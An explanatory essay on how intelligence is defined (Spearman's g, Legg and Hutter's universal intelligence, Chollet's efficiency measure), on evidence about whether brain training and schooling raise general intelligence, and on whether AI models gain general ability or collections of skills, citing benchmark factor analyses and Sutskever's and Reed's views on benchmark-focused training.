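In the early twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a general factor, g, contributes to performance on all of them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that some researchers define intelligence as g.

The calculation of g begins with correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 means that there is no such tendency. Suppose a large group of people takes five tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7. Researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely scores spread. The total variance is then 5. Next they look for the weighted sum of the five scores that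 captures as much of this total as possible, which statisticians call the first principal component. Here all five tests get the same weight, and the component captures

1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8, or 3.8 / 5 = 76% of the total.

The 1 is each test's correlation with itself, and the rest comes from its correlations with the other four. If the tests were unrelated, no weighted sum could capture more than 20%. Psychologists usually prefer factor analysis, a related method that excludes what is specific to each test. It gives g a share of 70% in this example.

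Researchers calculate a person's g from their test scores, so it cannot rise if the scores stay the same. IQ is a partial exception because it compares a person with a reference group, so it would rise if the group did worse. Legg and Hutter think this makes IQ unsuitable for machines, whose performance can differ by many orders of magnitude and changes as technology advances.

Some psychologists think of g as a real ability that causes good performance, not just the result of a calculation. Such an ability could rise without changing any test score if more specific abilities fell by just enough to cancel out the gain on every test, but then nobody would have any reason to think it had risen.

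The correlations do not prove such a cause exists. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that they could also appear if each test drew on a different mixture of many small, unrelated abilities. Suppose there are 100 such abilities, and each test uses 70 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 49, so their correlation will be about 49/70 = 0.7. The first component again captures about 76% of the variance, although this example includes no general ability.

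It is also unclear how wide a range of tasks g covers. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares g to physical fitness. Chollet expects that if people took tests in sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and throwing basketballs, their results would all correlate, and a physical g would emerge. This would not mean that a fit person could handle any physical task, since the human body is useless on Venus and in most of the ocean. Intelligence tests likewise contain only problems that people can solve, so g cannot show how general human intelligence is compared with everything a mind might do.

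### A score for every possible environment

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would also work for animals and machines. From dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they distilled the idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is an agent, which is anything that receives information and chooses actions. An environment, μ, might be a game, a maze or a simulated world. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and the rewards determine the goal. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and the total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

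K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They point out that IQ tests also reward this preference. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, though a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58.

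If there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A generalist that earned 0.9 in both of the simpler environments and nothing in the third would score 0.9/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.141. A specialist that earned a perfect 1 in the third and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score, below that of a crude program that only records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one.

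Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. But the formula still defines what it would mean to improve intelligence. Υ is a weighted sum of an agent's performance across environments, so it cannot rise unless performance improves in at least one of them. Legg and Hutter accept this. They allow that an agent with no goals might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say its intelligence would be "unobservable" and have no practical consequences.

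A high Υ is not necessarily useful to people either. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with no knowledge except a preference for simple explanations. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that you would not want to ride in a self-driving car operated by such an agent. Google's self-driving system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving, but it starts with a good deal of knowledge about our own.

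### How the choice of weights changes the ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on which universal computer runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. For some purposes the choice hardly matters, because a fixed-length program can translate one machine's programs into another's. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, where changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. There can be no such guarantee for AIXI, which has to act as well as predict. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the program's length in bits is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

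*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly this can distort the ranking. In one example, an agent's first action determines whether it receives the maximum reward forever or no reward at all. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, any agent that makes the right first choice scores above 0.999 and any agent that makes the wrong one scores below 0.001, regardless of how they perform in other environments.

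Even AIXI can score near the minimum. It uses a reference machine to decide which environments to expect, and it is guaranteed the top score only if the same machine supplies the weights. Suppose AIXI's own machine leads it to expect that if it ever does anything, it will never receive another reward. As long as doing nothing brings a little reward, AIXI will keep doing nothing and never learn that this expectation is wrong. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI's score can get arbitrarily close to the minimum in this way. They also prove that every computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, gets nearly the maximum score under some reference machine.

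Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the ranking could shift with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to identify a natural one. One could require a machine whose programs are easy to translate to and from those of some standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

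*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight them. So although universal intelligence does not depend on any particular task, it still depends on a disputed choice about how much each task counts.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what to measure. He argues that skill is a poor sign of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

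For Chollet, skill is what intelligence produces, and intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires it. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system has before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is high if the simplest behaviour that works in practice sessions would need a lot of changes to work in the final test. Chollet expresses all three relative to the amount of information in the shortest program that solves the task.

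Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.3 units of experience and the second needs 0.9. The first scores 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and the second scores 0.5/1.0 = 0.5. The first is therefore two and a half times as intelligent on this task, though both are now equally good at it.

On this definition, two systems can have the same final skill on every task and still differ in intelligence. A person who becomes a strong chess player in two years may be more intelligent than an equally strong player who needed ten. That difference would show in their performance after the same number of hours of practice. But if two systems reach the same skill after the same experience, Chollet counts the one with less built-in knowledge as more intelligent, even though an observer who watched both practise might see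 no difference.

This comes closest of these definitions to separating intelligence from performance, but it still relies on tasks. Knowledge and experience count only if they are relevant to a task, and without a task there is no skill to acquire.

Chollet also thinks that a scale of intelligence makes sense only for a stated range of tasks. People are good at some problems and bad at others that look almost the same. For example, they can find a nearly optimal short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every mind on one absolute scale. He argues that the only range people can meaningfully assess at present is tasks that matter to people, and he admits that the value of each task is subjective. After Leike and Hutter's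 result, this subjectivity looks like an advantage, because anyone who uses Chollet's formula has to state which weights they chose.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s seem to pose a problem for every definition of general ability. They imply that if all possible situations count equally, every learning method does equally well on average in cases it has not seen.

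The smallest useful example has three mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, which makes eight possible situations. A learner finds out about the first two mushrooms and has to predict the third. If the first two are edible, two situations remain, because the third could be either. A learner that expects the third to match is right in one of them, and a learner that expects the opposite is right in the other. The same holds for any other result for the first two, so each method is right in four of the eight situations. A learner that ignores the evidence and always answers "poisonous" does just as well. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes the general pattern, in which every situation where a method succeeds has an inverse where it fails.

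The weak point is the assumption that all situations are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that nothing justifies this assumption and that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all situations are equally likely, what a learner has seen doesn't help it predict the rest, as with the lamp whose rule was picked at random. But mushrooms that grow together often belong to the same species. Suppose the third mushroom matches the first two nine times out of ten when those two are alike. In those cases the first learner is right 90% of the time and the contrarian only 10%.

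The theorem still shows that every learner, including AlexNet, needs an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods require the user to supply this bias as a model, meaning a set of candidate rules, and then do as well as they can with that model. One method can therefore work in many settings if someone supplies a suitable model for each. Chollet similarly thinks that people's inborn assumptions about objects, numbers and space are the source of their ability to learn, not a limit on it. The assumption that objects don't vanish when nobody is looking, for example, helps with a very wide range of tasks because it holds in kitchens and laboratories alike. A broad ability is possible because the world has regularities that many tasks share.

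Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their definition, because they do not weight all environments equally. They are right, and their definition avoids the conclusion that no learner is better than any other. But Leike and Hutter's result shows that the ranking of learners then depends on the weights. Anyone who calls one system more intelligent than another in general is therefore also making a claim about which tasks are likely to come up or worth doing.

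### Whether intelligence fits on one scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they argue that there are too many goals and environments, and that any way of listing and weighting them is arbitrary. If one way gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different number.

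Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in housework, while system B scores 60 and 65. A wins by 65 to 62.5 if the two count equally, but B wins by 63 to 60 if housework counts for 60% of the total, and neither weighting is a mistake.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence, with superhuman abilities in some areas and surprising failures in others. They warn against drawing broad conclusions from one kind of test. A program that makes a ridiculous mistake may still have outstanding general intelligence, just as we don't consider people less intelligent for falling for optical illusions. A high IQ score also doesn't show that a program can handle the wide range of situations that a person with that score could.

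Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) defends the ordinary idea of intelligence against the related complaint that predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which AI helps to build ever better AI, depend on Platonism. Platonism here is the belief that intelligence is a pure essence, separate from the many things intelligent beings do. Alexander replies that intelligence only has to exist in the way strength does. When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, boxing and so on. One word can cover all these claims because they are usually true or false together.

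He argues that the same holds for intelligence. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, almost as strongly as the grip strength of people's two hands, at 0.76. He concedes that nobody can say objectively whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven, but Einstein was certainly smarter than a toddler.

The two positions overlap. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, and Alexander accepts that many comparisons have no answer. A system that scored 95 in mathematics and 70 in housework would beat both A and B under any weighting, just as a container ship is larger than a person by any measure of size. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong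 person can open it. Whoever opens it can become stronger still, and we can understand why without a theory of the essence of strength. Similarly, an AI would have to be good at the particular jobs involved in making better AI, such as designing chips.

Alexander disagrees with Chilson and Schwitzgebel mainly about how closely different abilities go together. Alexander has the better case about people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who divides human intelligence into several separate kinds, but positive correlations among mental tests are among the most reproducible findings in psychology. Their case is stronger for machines. Abilities may go together in people partly because nearly everyone has the same basic equipment, including eyes, hands, language and a long-term memory. Most people who can pass a written driving test can also learn to drive, but a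 chatbot might get full marks on the written test without being able to steer, and a program trained only to steer could not read the questions.

One possible reply is that more computing power and more data improve many abilities at once, as Alexander thinks they did between GPT-2 and GPT-4. We would have to measure whether the scores of AI systems share a common factor, because a definition cannot settle it.

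### Tasks in general

None of these definitions depends on any particular task. If researchers drop one of the five tests in the example of g, the first component captures (1 + 3 × 0.7)/4 = 77.5% of the remaining variance, almost the same share as before. Spearman called this the indifference of the indicator, meaning that any varied set of mental tests should measure the same g. Removing chess from Legg and Hutter's sum lowers an agent's score by at most the tiny weight that chess had. Chollet's average doesn't depend on any one task either, provided that the range of tasks is wide. But without any tasks, there would be no scores to correlate, no rewards to add up and no skills to acquire.

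Intelligence, like fitness but unlike height, is defined by performance. To call a system more intelligent is to claim that it performs better, or learns more efficiently, over some broad range of tasks, and whoever makes that claim ought to be able to describe the range. This definition leaves open how to make a system or a person more intelligent. Fitness is defined by what a body can do, yet a smoker can become fitter by giving up cigarettes, without practising any sport. Alexander gives iodine supplements as a similar example for the mind. They raised the IQ of whole populations by a few points, although taking them is not practice for any test.

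## Whether people can raise their general intelligence by training

Practice can make people more intelligent in general only if it produces transfer, which means that training on one task improves performance on another. A violinist who takes up the viola benefits from near transfer, because the instruments are similar. If her violin lessons also made her better at geometry, that would be far transfer. Training that raised general intelligence would have to produce far transfer to many tasks.

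### Guessing areas and marking verbs

Nineteenth-century schools often defended Latin and geometry as mental exercise, on the theory that studying them strengthened attention and memory for other work. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) tested this theory by training people on one small task and measuring their performance on others before and after the training.

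In one experiment, six people guessed the areas of paper shapes. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, looking up the true area after each guess. By the end, their average errors on the rectangles ranged from 0.4 to 4 square centimetres. On triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size, the errors ranged from 5.2 to 21, and two of the six were less accurate than before training. The comparison slightly favours the rectangles, because people could check their guesses only on those. In another experiment, one person who spent about 250 minutes marking verbs in English texts became 30% faster and made half as many errors. On other parts of speech, the same person was barely faster and made 50 errors instead of 15.

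One of the six did improve greatly on the other shapes, and that person's average error fell from 28 to 5.2. Thorndike and Woodworth explained that this person had noticed they tended to guess too low and now corrected for it with every shape. They concluded that practice on one task probably improves another only where the two share "identical elements", such as a habit or a piece of knowledge that helps with both.

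The two psychologists admitted that these were rough experiments on a handful of people. They also pointed out that they had measured only how well people did on the second task, and that training might still help people learn it faster. Faster learning would be the more important effect under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, but most later studies have not measured it either.

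### From 7 digits to 79

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase paid a student, Steve Faloon, to practise remembering numbers. In Nautilus' *Not all practice makes perfect*, Ericsson describes him as about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find. Faloon listened to random digits and repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got them all right and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. After more than 230 hours, he could reliably repeat 79 digits, up from 7, according to *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980).

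Faloon, a keen runner, remembered groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then organised these groups into larger ones so that he could recall them in order. Chase and Ericsson attributed such feats to experts' ability to retrieve long-term knowledge fast enough for it to serve as short-term memory. When the experimenters switched to letters, which he could not turn into running times, Faloon remembered about six.

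Intelligence tests include recalling lists of digits because, in people who haven't practised, the number of digits they can recall gives some indication of their short-term memory. Faloon's score rose elevenfold with practice, but it no longer measured his short-term memory.

### How a score can rise without the ability

A test samples only a small part of what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a vocabulary test has 40 words drawn at random from a dictionary of 40,000, and a woman who knows half the dictionary gets 20 right. If she looks up the 20 words she missed and takes the test again, her score doubles, but her vocabulary has grown by only 0.1%.

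People can also improve without seeing the same questions twice. They get used to the format, spend less time on questions they can't answer, or learn that the missing shape in a puzzle usually follows one of a few rules. In a 2017 trial, *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, scores on several reasoning tests rose between the first session and the last, but they rose about as much in people who had done no training, so the likely cause was having taken the tests before. Expectations matter too, because people who believe they have become cleverer may try harder.

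If training raises g, scores should rise most on the tests that correlate most strongly with it. A test's correlation with g is called its g loading. In one set of 17 tests that researchers used to study memory training, the loading was 0.71 for a puzzle test in which people complete a grid of shapes, and 0.21 for a test of how fast they can compare strings of letters. If training raised everyone's g by half a standard deviation and changed nothing else, scores would rise by 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.36 standard deviations on the first test and by about 0.1 on the second, or roughly 5 and 1.5 points on the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. A large gain on one test and none on the others would suggest that training had improved a narrower skill.

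### Working-memory training

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People with more of it tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge. It therefore seemed reasonable that training working memory might raise fluid intelligence. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), by Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues, reported that it did.

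The dual n-back is a hard training exercise. Every three seconds, a square appears somewhere on a screen while a voice reads out a letter. When n is 2, the player has to respond whenever the position or the letter matches the one from two turns earlier, and n goes up as the player improves. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that volunteers who trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days improved more on puzzle tests than people who had not trained, and that those who trained longer seemed to gain more.

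Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) showed in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* that the evidence for this result was weak. The original result combined four separate studies, some with only seven or eight people in a group. The 8-day group took a different puzzle test from the others, and the 19-day group had twice as long to finish as the 12-day and 17-day groups. Two of the four studies found no significant benefit. Because the comparison groups had done nothing between tests, the benefit might have come from motivation or expectation.

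Redick and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 24 young adults did 20 sessions of the dual n-back. Another 29 spent as long on an equally demanding game that hardly depends on working memory, in which they had to find a letter F among similar shapes. A third group of 20 did no training. Everyone took 17 tests before, halfway through and afterwards. Nearly all the n-back players got better at the n-back, but they did not gain more than the other groups on any of the 17 tests. Even so, 10 of 23 n-back players said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with 5 of the 49 people in the other groups. An experiment this small could easily have missed a small effect, but it should have detected one as large as the earlier studies reported.

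In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues published a much larger experiment, run with the BBC, that also gave disappointing results. For six weeks, 11,430 volunteers trained online. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised a wider mix that included memory, attention and mathematics, and a control group looked up the answers to obscure questions. People improved at whatever they practised, but there was almost no transfer even to similar tests. The group with memory exercises could remember an extra 0.03 of a digit after training, while the control group gained 0.2. At the memory group's rate, gaining one whole digit would take almost four years. The volunteers had to train for only ten minutes three times a week, so the results are weaker evidence about intensive courses.

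Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, explain much of the disagreement. Redick and colleagues cite one by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme, who found that working-memory training clearly helped with other working-memory tasks. On tests of nonverbal reasoning, trained people gained 0.38 standard deviations (nearly six IQ points) more than people who did nothing, but no more than people who did some other activity. In 2015, however, Jacky Au and colleagues estimated that n-back training raised IQ by three or four points. A year later, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme pooled 145 comparisons and again found no convincing far transfer when the control group also did some activity. In 2019 Giovanni Sala and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses, including some on chess, music and video games. After allowing for placebo effects and for the tendency of journals to publish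 positive results, they estimated that far transfer was zero.

Newer results fit this pattern. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, published in March 2025, reports a trial in which 103 healthy older adults either used a commercial brain-training app for three months or did another activity. The app's users improved on every task they had practised but on none of the other tasks tested.

Some researchers think the right kind of training could still work. *How to build better memory training games* suggests that the results may vary because training schedules, tests and individuals differ. It also reports that the people who improve most at the n-back have gained most in reasoning. This is weak evidence, since more motivated people will probably do better on both.

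### What a year of school adds

If training can raise general intelligence, schooling is a much better place to look than the n-back. Twenty n-back sessions take about ten hours, whereas a school year takes around a thousand and covers many subjects. People who stay in education longer have higher IQs, but this is partly because children with high IQs stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 142 estimates, covering 615,812 people, from studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling on IQ from the effect of IQ on schooling.

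Some of these studies used changes in the law. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, one district at a time, so researchers could compare young men who had grown up under the old and new rules. Across studies of such reforms, an extra year of school added 2.1 IQ points on average. Other studies compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling, and found a gain of 5.2 points. A third set of studies followed people into later life, adjusted for their score on an earlier test, and found a gain of 1.2 points.

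The reforms provide the most convincing figure, because families did not choose them, and the gains showed no sign of fading in people tested as late as age 71. The 5.2-point gain was measured in children of about ten, and nobody has checked whether it lasts. It was also larger on tests of taught subjects, such as reading and arithmetic (6.2 points), than on other tests (3.8). The smallest figure may still be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* points out that the earlier test is imperfect. If a bright child gets a low score on a bad day, she is still likely to stay in education and do well later, and the calculation will count ability she already had as a gain from extra schooling.

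Schooling raises IQ scores, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob call it the most consistent and durable method yet found. But they could not tell whether schooling raises g or adds a collection of skills, because most of the studies they pooled used scores from individual tests.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) addressed that question in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, using 1,091 people from around Edinburgh. Nearly all had taken an intelligence test at 11, in a 1947 national survey, and they took ten tests at about 70. The researchers compared three explanations of why people with more schooling did better at 70 than their scores at 11 predicted. In the first, schooling raises general intelligence (g), which raises all ten scores. In the second, schooling raises g and also directly affects particular tests. In the third, schooling affects only particular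 tests, not g.

The third explanation fitted best. Schooling was directly linked to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to memory for stories. It was not directly linked to the other three, which are typical tests of working memory and asked people to repeat or rearrange short sequences of numbers, letters or positions.

This is evidence for separate skills, but it comes from one study, and all three explanations fitted the data well. Sixty years of work, illness and ageing separated school from the later tests, so an early effect on g could have faded. Most participants had also spent a similar time at school, an average of 10.7 years with a standard deviation of about one. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that schooling improved working memory and fluid intelligence as well as knowledge in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. That effect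 looks broader, but better scores on several kinds of test could still come from separate skills.

### The Flynn effect

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. This is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, so the rise doesn't show in ordinary scores. The largest gains were on puzzle tests with few words. The average score of Dutch conscripts on one of these tests rose about 20 points between 1952 and 1982, which is far too fast for genetic change to explain.

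If the gains had been in general intelligence, the average person in 1900 would have had an IQ of about 70 by later standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Flynn found this absurd. He thought scores had risen because schools and modern jobs had taught people to think in abstract categories. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The test gives full marks for saying that both are mammals.

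The rise in scores was probably not mainly a rise in g. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier, which found across many kinds of test that the abilities that improved most tended to have lower g loadings. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues also showed in 2004 that people from different generations with the same underlying ability could get different scores on the same test, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Those who think g rose can point to the puzzle tests with the largest gains, which have some of the highest g loadings. Even if g did not rise much, the gains are useful, because someone who has learned to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases can use those skills in many modern jobs.

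### What carries over to machines

Faloon's memory for digits supports Chollet's warning that enough practice can produce skill without intelligence. Sutskever makes the same point by comparing two students who practise programming for very different lengths of time. To tell skill from intelligence, researchers have to test a system on tasks unlike those it trained on, as Thorndike and Woodworth did when they tested people on triangles.

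Researchers can test the effects of training more cleanly on machines than on people. An engineer can make two exact copies of a network, train only one and give both the same test. Expecting to improve can't affect the scores, and taking the test doesn't change either copy unless the engineer lets it learn from the questions.

The failure of brain training, however, is weak evidence about whether engineers can build a more intelligent machine. A twenty-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours, so ten hours of the n-back adds less than 0.01% to her waking experience. Pre-training creates nearly all of a network's abilities from nothing, and the closest human equivalent is childhood. Experience does seem to have broad effects in childhood. In Bucharest, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children in orphanages either to move to foster families or to stay. At four and a half,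 those who moved had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to stay.

No one can enlarge a person's brain or replace the way it learns, so all studies of training and schooling change only what people do with the brains they have. But engineers can add units to a neural network, redesign it, or start again with a different learning algorithm. Any of these changes might improve performance on many tasks at once, even if practice on a single task never does.

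## Whether AI systems gain intelligence or a collection of skills

From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI built much larger networks and trained them on much more text, and each model did better than the one before on nearly every written task. This is the best evidence that developers can raise intelligence without choosing which tasks to train for. But a network that learns from much of the internet also practises thousands of tasks, so it may have gained either a general ability or an enormous collection of skills.

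### What pre-training improved

Engineers used to build a separate program for each language task, such as translating, summarising or judging whether a film review was favourable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes how researchers recast these tasks as text prediction around 2018, and soon found that enlarging a single network seemed to improve performance on all of them. Sutskever similarly told Patel that with more pre-training, "the model gets better at everything, more or less uniformly".

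Patel suggested that pre-training may instead amount to 10,000 hours of practice that developers don't have to create, because people have already written it down. For example, a web page that gives the same recipe in French and English provides practice in translation, and a forum post followed by a corrected program provides practice in debugging. Sutskever didn't rule this out. He said it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its pre-training data, since any mistake might only mean that the data had little on that subject.

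### A common factor among models

If many tasks depend on one ability, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on others. Researchers check this with the methods psychologists use to calculate g, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test.

The early results differed in detail. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a single factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in 591 models' scores, and that Ruan and colleagues (2024) found a first component that accounted for about 80% of the variance in 77 models.

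Larger collections of benchmarks also have a dominant factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one component accounts for about half the variance in the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. The usual share in people is 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Whether two benchmarks test the same subject makes surprisingly little difference to how closely their scores correlate. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

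These correlations can arise without any transfer. If a school tests all its pupils from age five to fifteen on arithmetic and sprinting, the two sets of scores will correlate strongly because older children are better at both, even though running doesn't teach arithmetic. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation might vanish. AI models differ from one another far more than pupils do. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Two models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

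Size could have the same effect as age. If network size explained 70% of the variance on every test, and the other influences on the scores were unrelated, any two tests would correlate at 0.7. A dominant factor would then appear even if training on one test never helped with another.

Kearns measured how much of the correlation comes from model size, using a large set of open models and 19 short reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns controlled for each model's number of parameters, it fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. So size accounts for some of the common factor but apparently not most of it. Scale may still explain part of the remaining correlation, because the number of parameters doesn't measure how much text a model trained on.

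Kearns also found that a standard analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, while an analysis that included size divided most of it between two factors with 41% and 36%. Kearns takes this as a sign that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size. But the second analysis also adjusted the scores for the way they flatten out near 0% and 100%, and with that adjustment alone the shares were almost the same, 41% and 37%. The adjustment may therefore matter more here than including size.

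Even if size explained the whole factor, the discovery would still be useful to engineers. They could raise nearly every score by building a bigger network and training it on more text, much as a smoker can improve many aspects of their health by quitting. But the view that intelligence is more than a collection of skills depends on what happens when a developer trains a model on one task, which the factor doesn't show.

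### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds in which scores on different tasks would rise together, producing almost the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers must improve each ability separately, and they improve many because customers want models that can do many things.

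The second-largest component in Epoch AI's data may be evidence for the contingent world. Models score high on it if they are good at operating a computer or doing office work but poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and other work that takes a model many steps, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls the evidence weak because the component is only on the edge of statistical significance.

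*AGC-Bench* (2026) found a common factor in the creative work of 83 models. The factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across six creative domains and remained after the analysis controlled for differences in fluid reasoning. Creativity could therefore be a second broad ability, though controlling for reasoning removes only part of the effect of scale.

Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialised. In his analysis of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance in scores for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer treats this result as provisional. The later figure comes from only four models, and with so few, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if scores on the benchmarks are unrelated.

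### The two students

In his best-known argument that AI systems gain separate skills, Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve short, difficult problems against the clock. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for about 100 hours and also does very well. Asked which would have the better career, Patel chose the second, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate variations.

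Sutskever offered this in November 2025 to explain why models did so well on difficult tests and then made baffling mistakes. In his example, a programmer points out a bug, the model apologises and introduces another, and when the programmer points that out, the model brings back the first. He suspected that companies choose their reinforcement learning tasks with the benchmarks in mind because they want good scores at release. Choosing tasks this way would do less harm if the skills carried over well to other work, but Sutskever thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

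The comparison is persuasive that equal scores mean different things after 100 hours of practice and after 10,000, which is also why Chollet's formula divides by experience. It is less persuasive about the effects of practice. The second student was talented before the 100 hours began (Sutskever says such people have "it"), and nothing in the story suggests that the other 9,900 hours made the first student worse at anything. Someone with the second student's talent and the first student's diligence would presumably do best.

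The pattern Sutskever describes is often called jaggedness, which means that a system does very well on some tasks and poorly on others that look similar or easier. Jaggedness would be expected if models had learned separate skills, but it does not prove that they have, because a task that looks easy to a person may be hard for a system without human eyes, hands or memory.

### Reed's argument from practice

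*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) presents the most developed case for separate skills. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed considers the popular forecast that once AI can do AI research by itself, it will soon be superhuman at everything. He thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would mostly get better at tests.

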